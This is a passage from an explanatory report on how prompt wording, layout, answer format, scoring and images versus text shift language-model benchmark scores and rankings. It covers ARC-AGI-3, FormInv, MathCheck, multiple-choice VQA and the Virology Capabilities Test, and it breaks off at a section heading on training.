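The largest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a successor to ARC made up of small games whose rules the player must discover. Its score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the digits in the official test set-up with images, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 47.3. The shorter input may be one reason. A 64 by 64 grid takes about 4,000 tokens as text and about 300 as an image, so a long game fills the model's context window much sooner in text.

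The advantage depended on the set-up. Han and colleagues also built a fuller version in which the model could keep notes, look back at earlier frames and read exact colour values. With those tools, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.0 from images and about the same from digits, but it used more than twice as many tokens with digits.

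## FormInv: one theorem in eight wordings

A change of wording can alter a model's answer even when both versions are plain text. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) tested nine models on 103 mathematical theorems, each reworded in up to eight ways. They report that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swap ranks when the kind of rewording changes, but the two models differ by only two answers in each kind, so the swap could easily be due to chance. The study has better evidence that some models change their answers far more often than others, and that many of the supposedly equivalent wordings differ in meaning.

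### The theorems and their rewordings

The theorems come from Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematical proofs. GPT-4o wrote all 657 rewordings. Some kinds of rewording work only for certain theorems. For example, a comparison can be reordered only in a theorem that contains one.

| Kind of rewording | What changes |
|---|---|
| Synonym | One word replaces another with the same meaning |
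| Quantifier | "Every real number" becomes "any real number" |
| Active or passive | "n divides 0" becomes "0 is divisible by n" |
| Notation | "n mod n" becomes "n % n" |
| Connective | "If and only if" becomes "exactly when" |
| Reordered comparison | √x ≥ 0 becomes 0 ≤ √x |
| Unpacked definition | "Prime" becomes "has exactly two positive divisors" |
| Equivalent statement | The same fact appears in different mathematical language |

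Models had to reply TRUE or FALSE. Every theorem is true, so TRUE is the correct answer unless the rewording is faulty. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet could write at most 20 tokens, so their results describe answers given with almost no room for reasoning. Sun and colleagues' work on images suggests that format can matter much more when models answer without reasoning.

### Testing the claimed reversal

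The reversal comes from an initial set of 50 theorems, with 366 questions including the original wordings. Thomas and Thomas give failure rates as percentages, and only one set of counts fits both the percentages and the total.

| Rewording | GPT-4o failed | Claude Sonnet failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered comparison | 0 of 12 (0.0%) | 2 of 12 (16.7%) |
| Unpacked definition | 5 of 50 (10.0%) | 3 of 50 (6.0%) |

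The models differ on two reordered comparisons, both in GPT-4o's favour. In the exact version of McNemar's test, that is as likely as two tosses of a fair coin landing the same way:

p = 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5

For unpacked definitions, p depends on how many questions both models failed. The evidence for the reversal is strongest if Sonnet's three failures are all among GPT-4o's five. The models then differ on two questions, and p is again 0.5. With any less overlap, p is higher.

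A gap can reach p < 0.05 only if the models differ on at least six questions. At the published failure rates, that would take about 36 reordered comparisons. Even a gap of four answers in 24 comparisons would give p = 0.125. On the full set of 103 theorems, Sonnet failed 2 of 24 reordered comparisons (8.3%).

One of Sonnet's failures is also debatable. It answered TRUE when asked whether √x is at least 0 for every real number x, and FALSE when asked whether 0 is at most √x. Mathlib defines the square root of a negative number as 0, which makes the theorem true. In ordinary mathematics, −1 has no real square root, so FALSE is a defensible answer to both questions. The prompt asked for mathematical correctness and did not mention Mathlib's convention. Sonnet was still inconsistent, but the FALSE that counted against it may have been the better answer.

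Thomas and Thomas also compared the models' rankings for every pair of rewording kinds. Kendall's tau ranged from 0.06 to 0.84. Some kinds had so few questions that low values would be common even if the kind of rewording didn't change the models' true order.

### Counting only what a model already knows

Claude Haiku 4.5 got every wording right for 50% of the 50 theorems, and DeepSeek V3 did so for 82%. Their accuracies on individual questions were much closer, at 86.0% and 96.4%. Thomas and Thomas show that most of the 32-point gap follows from accuracy, though they also present it as a difference that accuracy doesn't reveal.

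Small error rates add up over several wordings, as they did over the ten test grids in *ConceptARC at Scale*. Each theorem has 7.3 wordings on average, including the original. If errors were independent, Haiku would get every wording right for about 33% of theorems (0.86⁷·³) and DeepSeek for 77%, a gap of 44 points. The measured gap is smaller because errors tend to fall on the same theorems.

The Conditional Inconsistency Rate (CIR) is meant to separate sensitivity to wording from ignorance of the theorem. It is

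CIR = (theorems right in the original wording but wrong in at least one rewording) / (theorems right in the original wording)

A model that gets the original wording wrong may not know the theorem, so its wrong answers to the rewordings are weak evidence that wording matters. To compare models fairly, Thomas and Thomas used the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording. For 18 of these theorems, Haiku got at least one rewording wrong, a CIR of 41.9%. DeepSeek did so for 2, or 4.7%.

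Chance is a poor explanation for this gap. Even if the two models failed on entirely different theorems, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.0004.

The rate still grows with the number of rewordings. With about 6.3 rewordings per theorem, a model that independently missed 8% of them would have a CIR of 41%, so Haiku's 41.9% does not mean that it fails two rewordings in five.

More seriously, a model that always answered TRUE would have a CIR of zero. Thomas and Thomas checked for this with five false statements, such as "every integer of at least 2 is prime", each in five wordings. DeepSeek wrongly called 8 of the 25 versions true, and Haiku did so for 2. Both models got every wording right for three of the five statements. DeepSeek's low CIR may therefore be partly due to a tendency to answer TRUE, though five statements are too few to show how much.

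On a separate set of 100 harder theorems, accuracy ranged from 38% to 81%, and all eight kinds of rewording had similar failure rates of 28% to 35%. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the most consistent answers across wordings, though they had not done so on the easier theorems. Reasoning may therefore reduce the effect of wording when a problem is hard enough to require reasoning.

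### When the wordings are not equivalent

Some of the apparent failures were correct answers to faulty questions. One theorem states that a number that divides two others also divides their sum. GPT-4o reworded this to say that the number divides the sum "exactly when it divides each", which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. The benchmark marked models wrong for correctly answering FALSE.

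A rewording that unpacked a definition had a similar fault. The theorem was about a structure in which the order of addition doesn't matter, but the rewording left that property out and then asked whether a + b = b + a. All the models answered FALSE, which was correct for the question as worded but counted as a failure. This raised every model's failure rate without changing the gap between GPT-4o and Sonnet.

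Thomas and Thomas searched for such faults by having an expert review each rewording that at least six of the nine models got wrong despite getting the original right. They found 11 faulty rewordings this way. In a separate check of 15 connective rewordings, 7 (47%) were faulty. In a test with deliberately altered statements, the method caught all eight rewordings that made a true statement false and flagged none of the correct ones.

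They then applied it to MathCheck, an existing benchmark of mathematical word problems, using four models and a threshold of three. It flagged 4 of 129 problems. The table shows how many problems each model got right in both the original wording and the rewording, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | All 129 problems | Without the four flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 (95.3%) | 123 of 125 (98.4%) |
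| GPT-4o | 122 (94.6%) | 119 of 125 (95.2%) |
| Claude Haiku | 121 (93.8%) | 121 of 125 (96.8%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 (93.0%) | 120 of 125 (96.0%) |

GPT-4o fell from second place to fourth when the four flagged problems were removed, because it had answered three of them as the benchmark intended and the other models had missed all four. It led Haiku by one problem before the removal and trailed it by two afterwards. Neither order reliably shows which model is better, but the change shows how easily a few questions can reorder models with close scores.

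The method is also biased because it selects problems that most models miss, so removing them can only hurt a model that got them right. That is fair only if the wording is faulty, not if the problem is just hard. In one flagged problem, the rewording gave a daily time as 30 minutes instead of 0.5 hours, and the models multiplied by 30 without converting the units. Thomas and Thomas blame the rewording, but the mistake may have been the models'. All four models missed the problem, so removing it did not affect their order.

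Thomas and Thomas also read 40 of the MathCheck problems themselves and found four questionable rewordings, none of them among the four that the method had flagged. One changed "four times as old" to "four times more than", which strictly means five times as old. A search based on wrong answers will miss a faulty question if most models give the answer its writer intended.

Faults of this kind can produce a false reversal. If one model answers the question as written and another answers the question the writer meant, the first loses points for a correct answer, but only on the faulty version. Changing the notation carries the same risk unless an exact rule converts one version into the other.

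### Labels, brackets and separators

Layout alone can also change a ranking. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* compares 48 layouts of multiple-choice image questions, which combine four kinds of label (such as A or 1), four styles of punctuation around the label and three ways of separating the options. The researchers rotated the options so that a preference for one position could not explain the results. In the most extreme case, the model LLaVA-OV moved from second-last to first, and its accuracy changed by nearly 50 points.

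Tokenization is part of the cause. When an option begins with "(A)", some tokenizers merge the opening bracket and the letter into one token, so the model never receives the plain "A" it must answer with. In layouts where this happened, average accuracy fell by 43.4 points for LLaVA-1.5, 30.6 for LLaVA-OV and 18.3 for Qwen2-VL. Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4 lost no accuracy, and Gemma 3's tokenizer always kept the label separate. The bracket can therefore reverse a ranking without any difference in how well the models understand the images.

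Newer models' scores varied less. Across the 48 layouts, GPT-5.2 nano scored between 57.2% and 61.4% and GPT-5.2 mini between 67.6% and 71.8%, so mini led in every layout.

Asking for a free-form answer instead of a choice among options changed some rankings substantially. Kendall's tau between the two formats' rankings was 0.67 on one dataset, 0.52 on another and 0.09 on a third. A different model judged the free-form answers, and the researchers did not systematically check its judgements on every dataset.

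Even one character in a prompt can affect the results. Many benchmarks include several worked examples before the question. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between those examples in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, the set of exam questions that REST also used.

| Model | Highest score | Lowest score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
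| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% | 33.7% | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0% | 41.5% | 23.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2% | 30.8% | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 33.0% | 45.6 |

Su and colleagues could make any of the three small models rank first by choosing the character. A larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters still had a range of 16 points.

These ranges compare the best and worst of 30 attempts, so they exaggerate the typical effect. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Its lowest score, 36 points below that average, came from using a question mark between examples and accounts for more than half of the total variance.

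Naming the separating character in the prompt also helped, raising Qwen2.5 7B's average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%. Much of the model's lost accuracy therefore came from misreading where one example ended and the next began.

### Small effects and crowded rankings

The effect was much smaller in *MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark, whose three prompts asked for summaries of 850 EU legal documents. The median model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models.

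Whether 14% is small depends on which models are compared. The fifteen models' scores span 0.242 points, so neighbours in the ranking are 0.017 apart on average. The typical prompt effect is twice that gap and can easily change their order.

The prompts were not equivalent either. The most specific one included instructions for four sections modelled on the reference summaries, and average scores were higher with it. An extreme result is also less likely among three prompts than among 30 separators or 48 layouts. The *MÖVE* result better indicates what happens when an evaluator chooses between sensible prompts, while the larger searches show what can go wrong with an unlucky choice.

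### How much comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from how testers score the answers. One common method, log-likelihood scoring, ignores what the model would write and counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Another searches the written answer for an exact pattern. Either method can mark a model wrong when it can produce the correct answer but would word it differently.

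The team tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, then had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each written answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 28 points with log-likelihood scoring and 0.5 points with the judge.

Model rankings also became steadier. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau. The table gives the average correlation between templates. The first three rows cover the same four open models under both methods, and the last row covers all seven models.

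| Benchmark | Automatic scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

MATH supports their argument especially well because its automatic scoring uses algebra software to recognise equivalent answers, and its rankings were stable without a judge. The problem is therefore poor scoring, and a judge is only one way to fix it.

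This may explain some of the single-character result. Su and colleagues measured average ARC-Challenge scores of 44.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 60.9% for Gemma 2 9B. Hua and colleagues, who used a judge, measured 82.6% and 90.3% for the same models. The prompts differed too, but gaps of 38 and 29 points suggest the separator study measured much besides scientific knowledge. Su and colleagues say their set-up was not designed to get the best score from any model.

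The argument is weaker for hard questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, a correlation of 0.50 still leaves a lot of disagreement between templates. Human reviewers checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 of those questions under 12 templates. The model was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of them, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. Better scoring cannot remove this inconsistency, because the answers themselves changed. Some may have been guesses, which a small difference in the prompt could easily alter.

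A judge can introduce its own errors. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge may be sensitive to how its instructions are worded, and that testers need to measure this sensitivity before relying on the judge. In *MÖVE*, three judges from different developers scored the same answers, and scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge. The judges agreed most on the factual correctness of short answers, which is close to the task Hua and colleagues gave their judge. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, the results barely changed.

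Scoring probably doesn't explain the gap between Haiku and DeepSeek in FormInv either, because the only valid answers were TRUE and FALSE. Hua and colleagues changed the instructions around a question and kept its content fixed, while Thomas and Thomas reworded the statement the model had to judge. Better scoring can credit a correct answer given in an unexpected form, but it can't remove the inconsistency when a model answers TRUE to one wording of a theorem and FALSE to another.

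## The Virology Capabilities Test: a safety evaluation that mixes text and images

Developers use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) as evidence of whether a model could help someone misuse biology. It has 322 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong, and 221 of them include an image. Leading models now score more than twice the average for expert virologists. These scores are of little use for measuring the effect of format, however, because no question appears both with and without an image.

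### Questions, scoring and first results

SecureBio, a research organisation that works on preventing pandemics, developed the test to measure tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers learn from colleagues rather than textbooks. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed each question. SecureBio dropped questions that non-experts could answer with a web search and left out material it judged too hazardous.

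OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes the scoring that SecureBio recommends. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

This rule makes the test much harder than ordinary multiple choice, because each statement is another chance to get the question wrong, as each test grid was in *ConceptARC at Scale*. If a question has six statements and errors are independent, a model that judges 90% of statements correctly gets 53% of questions right, and one that judges 78% correctly gets only 23%. Random guessing would succeed about 1.6% of the time, compared with 25% on a question with four options and one correct answer.

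When the test launched in 2025, experts averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. These scores cover different sets of questions, so SecureBio also compared o3 with each expert on the questions that expert had answered, and o3 outperformed 94% of the experts.

### Scores in 2026

Newer results come from SecureBio's pre-release assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

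| Model | Tester | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | SecureBio | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 58% |

The table is not a reliable ranking because the testers worked under different conditions. GPT-6 Astra refused some questions, and its score rises to 63.1% if refusals count as correct, which OpenAI treats as an upper bound. That 7.3-point increase is larger than the spread of scores in the table. To limit refusals, Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training. SecureBio now publishes a dashboard of scores from tests with identical configurations, which is a better basis for comparing developers.

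Leading models can swap places on this test without any change of format. In Anthropic's own results, Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% on an older version of the company's test software. On an updated version, which supports newer models' reasoning settings, Mythos 5 led by 59% to 55%. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and neither is statistically significant under the unpaired formula. With 322 questions and scores near 57%, a lead has to reach about 7.6 points before its 95% interval excludes zero.

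### The full set and the text-only subset

SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and reported detailed scores for the later one. That version scored 52.0% on the full set, the highest VCT score SecureBio had recorded at the time. SecureBio gives a margin of 0.3 points, which must describe variation between repeated runs of the same questions, because the standard error from the choice of 322 questions is about 2.8 points.

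The assessment charts models' scores on the full set and, separately, on the text-only subset. It would be natural to read a change in order between the two charts as a rank reversal caused by images. But the full set includes the text-only questions, so the first chart partly repeats the second. The full score F is a weighted average of the score I on the 221 questions with images and the score T on the 101 without:

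F = (221 × I + 101 × T)/322

Suppose a model scores 60% on the text-only questions and 52% on the full set. It must then score about 48% on the questions with images. The two charts would show a difference of 8 points, although the model's scores on the two groups of questions differ by nearly 12.

Even the 12-point difference would not isolate the effect of format, because the text-only questions may also cover easier problems, offer fewer statements to judge, or deal with methods that appear more often in a model's training data. Any of these could help one model more than another and change their order. The subset also has only 101 questions, so with scores near 50%, a lead must be about 14 points to be statistically significant in the unpaired test.

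SecureBio's other tests can differ from VCT in several ways at once. GPT-5.5 came first on VCT but scored 53.2% on World Class Bio, a text-only test of rare specialist knowledge, where GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2%. World Class Bio also covers different subjects and requires written answers. GPT-5.2 Pro refused about 16% of the questions, and its score counts only those it answered. That may have left it with an easier set of questions, as the transcription filter did for Gemma in REST.

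GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI's specialised model for biology, shows a similar pattern. OpenAI reports that it matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 on every biological evaluation in its card except the virology questions that require selecting all the true statements. The images, the scoring rule or the subject could each explain the exception.

### What a matched version would require

To isolate the effect of images, testers would need a second version of each of the 221 questions, with a written description in place of the image. These descriptions are difficult to write because an expert has to decide what matters in the image, and in a troubleshooting question that decision may be most of the answer. IsoBench had the same problem on a smaller scale, because some of its descriptions of science figures included reasoning that the model would otherwise have had to do. A description that lists everything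 visible gives away less, but it can obscure the important detail or mention something that only an expert would have noticed.

As a precaution, the describer could see only the image, not the question or the answer statements. Other virologists could then answer some questions from the image and others from the description. If they did much better with descriptions, the descriptions probably hinted at the answers, and if they did much worse, the descriptions probably left out relevant details.

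Two more test conditions would help to interpret the models' scores. Testers could supply the image and description together, as in SEAM and CrossMath. They could also supply neither, because models may be able to answer some VCT questions from the written scenario alone, just as they can answer many MMMU-Pro questions without the images.

With 221 matched questions, McNemar's test could detect a moderately large gap between formats. If changing the format altered whether a model was right on 66 questions, or about 30%, the number that went from wrong to right would have to differ from the number that went from right to wrong by at least 16 for the result to be statistically significant. This is a gap of 7.2 percentage points.

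A much easier experiment would use software to render the 101 text-only questions as images. The two versions of each question would match almost exactly, and no expert would have to describe any images. But like REST, the experiment would measure only how well a model works from text in an image, not how well it interprets a laboratory photograph.

### Models that receive no images

A text-only model can take the full test only if testers leave out the images or replace them with descriptions. Marking the image questions as wrong would produce a low score however much the model knew. A model that got 60% on the text-only questions and zero on the rest would score 18.8% overall, below the expert average of 22.1% that Anthropic uses as its benchmark. Even a perfect score on the text-only questions would give 31.4% overall, barely above the 31% that OpenAI uses, roughly the score of an expert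 at the 80th percentile.

Whether the low score is misleading depends on who is using the model. Someone who can describe a photograph accurately could get much of the model's help without showing it the image, while someone who cannot recognise what is in the photograph might get very little. A second model that accepts images could also write the description, but it would include any errors that model made in reading the image.

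Scoring only the text questions creates the opposite problem. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports scores on the text-only portion of VCT of 60% for the version available to software developers and 71% for the web version. It compares both with the experts' average of 22.1% and describes the results as superhuman. But the experts' average comes from a test that includes images, so the people and models were scored on different sets of questions. Grok 4's lead is large enough that easier questions alone may not explain it, but the size of the lead is unknown without the experts' scores on the text-only questions.

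### Selecting an answer and writing one

Changing the kind of answer requested is easier than replacing an image, because the question can stay the same. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes an example involving VCT. OpenAI first tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on a version in which each question had one correct option, and the two models tied. SecureBio later tested both on a version that required them to select all the true statements. The intervals below assume 322 questions in each version.

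| Answer required | o3 | o1 | o3's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct option | 59% | 59% | 0 | −7.6 to +7.6 |
| All true statements | 44% | 35% | +9 | +1.5 to +16.5 |

Both models clearly scored lower under the stricter rule, although the earlier version also had a slightly different set of questions. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated, meaning scores had stopped rising even though models were still improving. A ceiling at 59% would be surprisingly low. SecureBio found only a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers.

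The tie could also be due to chance. o3's lead was 9 points larger under the stricter rule, but the standard error of that change is about 5.5 points, so the confidence interval for the change includes zero. The results show that the answer format affects how high the models score, but they do not establish that it affects how the two models compare.

The expert average was also measured in one particular answer format. The experts had to select all the true statements, while Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the version with one correct option. Reed and colleagues add the experts' scores to Google's results and note the mismatch. Part of any lead Gemini has in that comparison comes from taking an easier test.

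OpenAI avoided this mismatch with ProtocolQA, a set of questions about errors in published laboratory procedures. It rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions to require short written answers and had 19 scientists with PhDs answer the rewritten version. GPT-6 Astra had the following results on this test and OpenAI's three other tests of laboratory knowledge.

| Test | Answer required | Score | Refusals counted as correct | Expert threshold |
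|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | All true statements | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Tacit knowledge | One of four options | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| ProtocolQA | Written | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Written | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

ProtocolQA is the only test on which GPT-6 Astra stayed below the threshold under both ways of counting refusals. The original multiple-choice questions are part of LAB-Bench, a collection that Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, judged largely saturated by June 2025. A much newer model scored only 41% when it had to write the answers, so the written version is probably far harder. But OpenAI's card gives no multiple-choice score for GPT-6 Astra, so the difference between its scores on the two formats is unknown.

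A model can do at least as well as experts when it has to write its answers, as GPT-6 Astra did when it passed the threshold on TroubleshootingBench. Open questions are usually harder for people too, so switching to them does not necessarily change how a model compares with experts.

The shortfall on ProtocolQA is also less certain than it appears. With refusals counted as correct, the model scores 45.4% on 108 questions, and the 95% interval of about 36% to 55% includes the threshold. On the tacit-knowledge test, counting refusals as correct moves the model from well below the threshold to above it. An evaluator would have to rule out refusals as the cause of these differences before attributing them to answer format.

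### Whether the scores measure the risk

A high score on troubleshooting questions matters for safety only if it predicts what someone could do with the model's help. Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, examined eight developers' biological evaluations to see how well they support such a prediction. They consider VCT more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP, another common set of questions about hazardous knowledge, because it covers practical problems that virologists have encountered. The errors in ProtocolQA are artificial by comparison, and a person trying to follow a published procedure could look up the correct version.

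Ho and Berg mainly argue that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because real projects also require physical skill, equipment and repeated experiments, which the questions don't test. They conclude that the tests are not strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They still think Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its safeguards in 2025, because the evidence could not rule out the risk.

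A low score is reassuring only if the test presents problems in a form the model can handle and accepts answers in a form it can give. The text-only model that scored 18.8% on the full set would look safe for a reason that has little to do with its knowledge of virology. A model that does poorly with images might help considerably more when a user types a description. Ho and Berg do not compare formats, so their analysis does not estimate how often this happens.

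Matched versions of the questions would show whether a model that scores high with images also scores high with text. But a model that did equally well on both could still be useless to someone without the skill to carry out its advice, and testing for that requires human participants.

### People working with a model

In VCT, a model receives a complete description of the problem and answers once, which the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* identifies as a limitation. A real user can ask follow-up questions, send another photograph, or try a suggestion and report the result. The user also decides what to show the model and how to describe it, so the user partly determines the format.

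Trials published in 2026 found that AI models helped people much more on written questions than in the laboratory. Novices who could consult several models for hours were about four times as accurate on biology questions as novices without them (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). They were still less accurate than the models alone, so they did not make full use of the models' ability, perhaps because they asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

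In a separate randomised trial, 153 novices carried out practical laboratory tasks with or without AI help. Those with help did an estimated 1.42 times as well, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either no benefit or a large one. Participants used models from mid-2025, so the result may understate what newer models can add.

Anthropic gave five biologists with PhDs, each paired with a language model expert, 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease using Mythos 5.1. Two of the five teams had expertise in plant disease. These specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. No team worked without AI, so that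 opinion is the only evidence of how much the model contributed.

These trials come closer than VCT to measuring what people can do with a model, but they do not isolate format either. A participant who does badly may have sent an unclear photograph, written a poor description or misunderstood a good answer. To separate these causes, researchers could randomly assign some participants to send photographs and others to type descriptions of what they see, using the same model and laboratory tasks. The difference between the groups would measure how format affects the person and model together. Giving the model an expert's description of the same photographs would then help show how much of that difference came from the participants' own descriptions.

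## Eliciting a model's best performance across formats

A model that misreads a photograph may still do well from a description of it, so an evaluator who wants to measure its best performance has to find the format that suits the model. Researchers have tried combining formats, converting one into another, using different formats for different steps, and retraining the model. Each method raised some scores, but several of the published gains are measured against images alone, and a plain text version often does as well.

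### Giving the model every version at once

IsoCombination, which Fu and colleagues tested on IsoBench, puts every version of a problem into one prompt. For a maximum-flow problem, the model receives the drawing, the matrix and the story together. With their other method, IsoScratchPad, the model first describes the drawing, then solves the problem from that description alone.

| Task | Model | Image | Best text | All versions | Own description |
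|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow | GPT-4 Turbo | 36.7 | 56.3 | 65.6 | 52.3 |
| Maximum flow | Claude 3 Opus | 12.5 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 22.7 |
| Connectivity | GPT-4 Turbo | 75.8 | 95.1 | 83.6 | 82.0 |
| Connectivity | Claude 3 Opus | 53.1 | 94.5 | 85.2 | 63.3 |
| Physics | GPT-4 Turbo | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| Physics | Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 89.3 | 88.0 | 78.7 |
| Chemistry | GPT-4 Turbo | 69.3 | 94.7 | 92.0 | 88.0 |
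| Chemistry | Claude 3 Opus | 72.0 | 90.7 | 89.3 | 73.3 |

Combining the versions always beat the image alone. The largest gain over the best single version was 9.4 points (12 of 128 problems), for GPT-4 Turbo on maximum flow. The unpaired interval for that gain runs from about −3 to 21 points, so it could be due to chance.

The losses on connectivity are better established. GPT-4 Turbo scored 11.5 points lower with all the versions than with the story alone, and Claude scored 9.3 points lower. Neither interval includes zero. The combined prompt added both the drawing and the matrix, so the scores do not show which of them caused the losses.

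Newer models showed the same split on SEAM's graph questions, where adding the drawing to the matrix helped GPT-5 and hurt Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because extra information can lower a model's performance, an evaluator has to test the combination as a separate format.

### Turning the image into text first

Fu and colleagues tested three models on four tasks, and IsoScratchPad raised every model's image score on every task. They report that the largest gain in science was 14.4 points, but their detailed results show gains of 14.7 points for Gemini 1.0 Pro in physics and 18.7 for GPT-4 Turbo in chemistry. The method beat the best text version only once, when Gemini got five more of the 75 physics questions right from its own descriptions than from the researcher's.

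The method is therefore mainly useful when a problem exists only as an image, as 221 of the VCT questions do. It also depends on the model describing the relevant details. On a physics question about which of two pairs of magnets had the stronger force between them, Claude described the distance between the magnets but left out their sizes, and got the answer wrong.

When the image contains only printed words, the model can transcribe it instead of describing it. Van Sprang and colleagues told models to transcribe each REST question before solving it. The changes below are in percentage points relative to answering directly from the image, and include only questions the model had transcribed correctly in a separate check.

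| Model | MMLU | School science | Arithmetic | Equation puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | −13.1 | −12.8 | −3.4 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | +1.2 | +1.1 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Phi-4 | +2.2 | +9.0 | +6.2 | −4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −0.3 | +0.2 | +9.1 | −5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −3.5 | −2.5 | +0.4 | +10.1 |

DeepSeek-VL2-Small's score on MMLU fell from 51.2% to 38.1%, far more than chance would explain on a set of that size. The transcript may have used up some of the 1,024 tokens allowed for the answer, or distracted a weak model from the question, but the study did not test either explanation. The changes on the puzzles are less certain because there are only 150 puzzles, and GPT-5 mini solved just one more than before.

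A model's score can depend heavily on whether it transcribes and solves a problem in one reply or two. On images of GSM8K arithmetic problems, Sun and colleagues found that InternVL3-8B scored 42.5% when it answered directly, 0% when it had to transcribe and solve in a single reply, and 87.9% when it received its own transcript in a second prompt. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9%, 0% and 96.1% in the same three conditions. If a model can solve nearly every problem but scores zero, the prompt or the scoring is probably the cause. For example, the model may have stopped after the transcript.

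Using two prompts did not always help either. On HumanEval, a test of writing Python programs, three of the seven models scored zero when working from their own transcripts. Sun and colleagues suggest that transcription loses the indentation, which is part of Python's grammar. The overall number of misread words correlated only weakly with how well a model answered (0.238 across models and tasks), perhaps because a few critical digits or operators matter more than the rest.

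### Finding a rule in pictures and applying it in text

A model can also use different formats for different parts of a problem. In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) tried this on 400 of the coloured-grid ARC puzzles. The model first saw the example grids as pictures and wrote down the rule in words. It then received this written rule, along with the example and test grids as digits, and produced the answer.

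The team measured each step separately by varying its format while keeping the other step's format the same. Each column heading lists the format for finding the rule, then the format for applying it.

| Model | Text, text | Pictures, text | Pictures, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 13.5% | 6.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.25% | 38.75% | 23.75% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

Finding the rule from pictures raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points. Applying it to pictures lowered accuracy by an average of 15.0 points according to the paper, or 14.25 according to the scores above. The two averages differ because the paper lists Gemini's score with pictures and then text as 40.75% in its prose and 38.75% in its table.

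The loss is large for every model and clearly not due to chance. The gain, 12 to 14 puzzles per model, is less certain because the unpaired interval for the average just includes zero. Still, all three models improved, and a paired test might confirm the gain. The pattern also fits the ConceptARC results, in which models working from images stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid.

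Zhang and colleagues added a visual check. They showed the model its answer as a picture, had it judge whether the answer matched the examples, and had it try again if not, for up to three rounds. With both methods, Gemini's score rose from 35.0% to 42.25% and o4-mini's from 42.25% to 46.75%.

Those comparisons favor the new method, because the baseline had only one attempt. A fairer comparison gives text-only checking the same three rounds. In that comparison, GPT-4o scored 8.75% with text checks and 12.0% with visual ones, while o4-mini scored 43.25% with text checks and 44.75% with visual ones, a difference of six puzzles.

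### Training a model on its own reasoning

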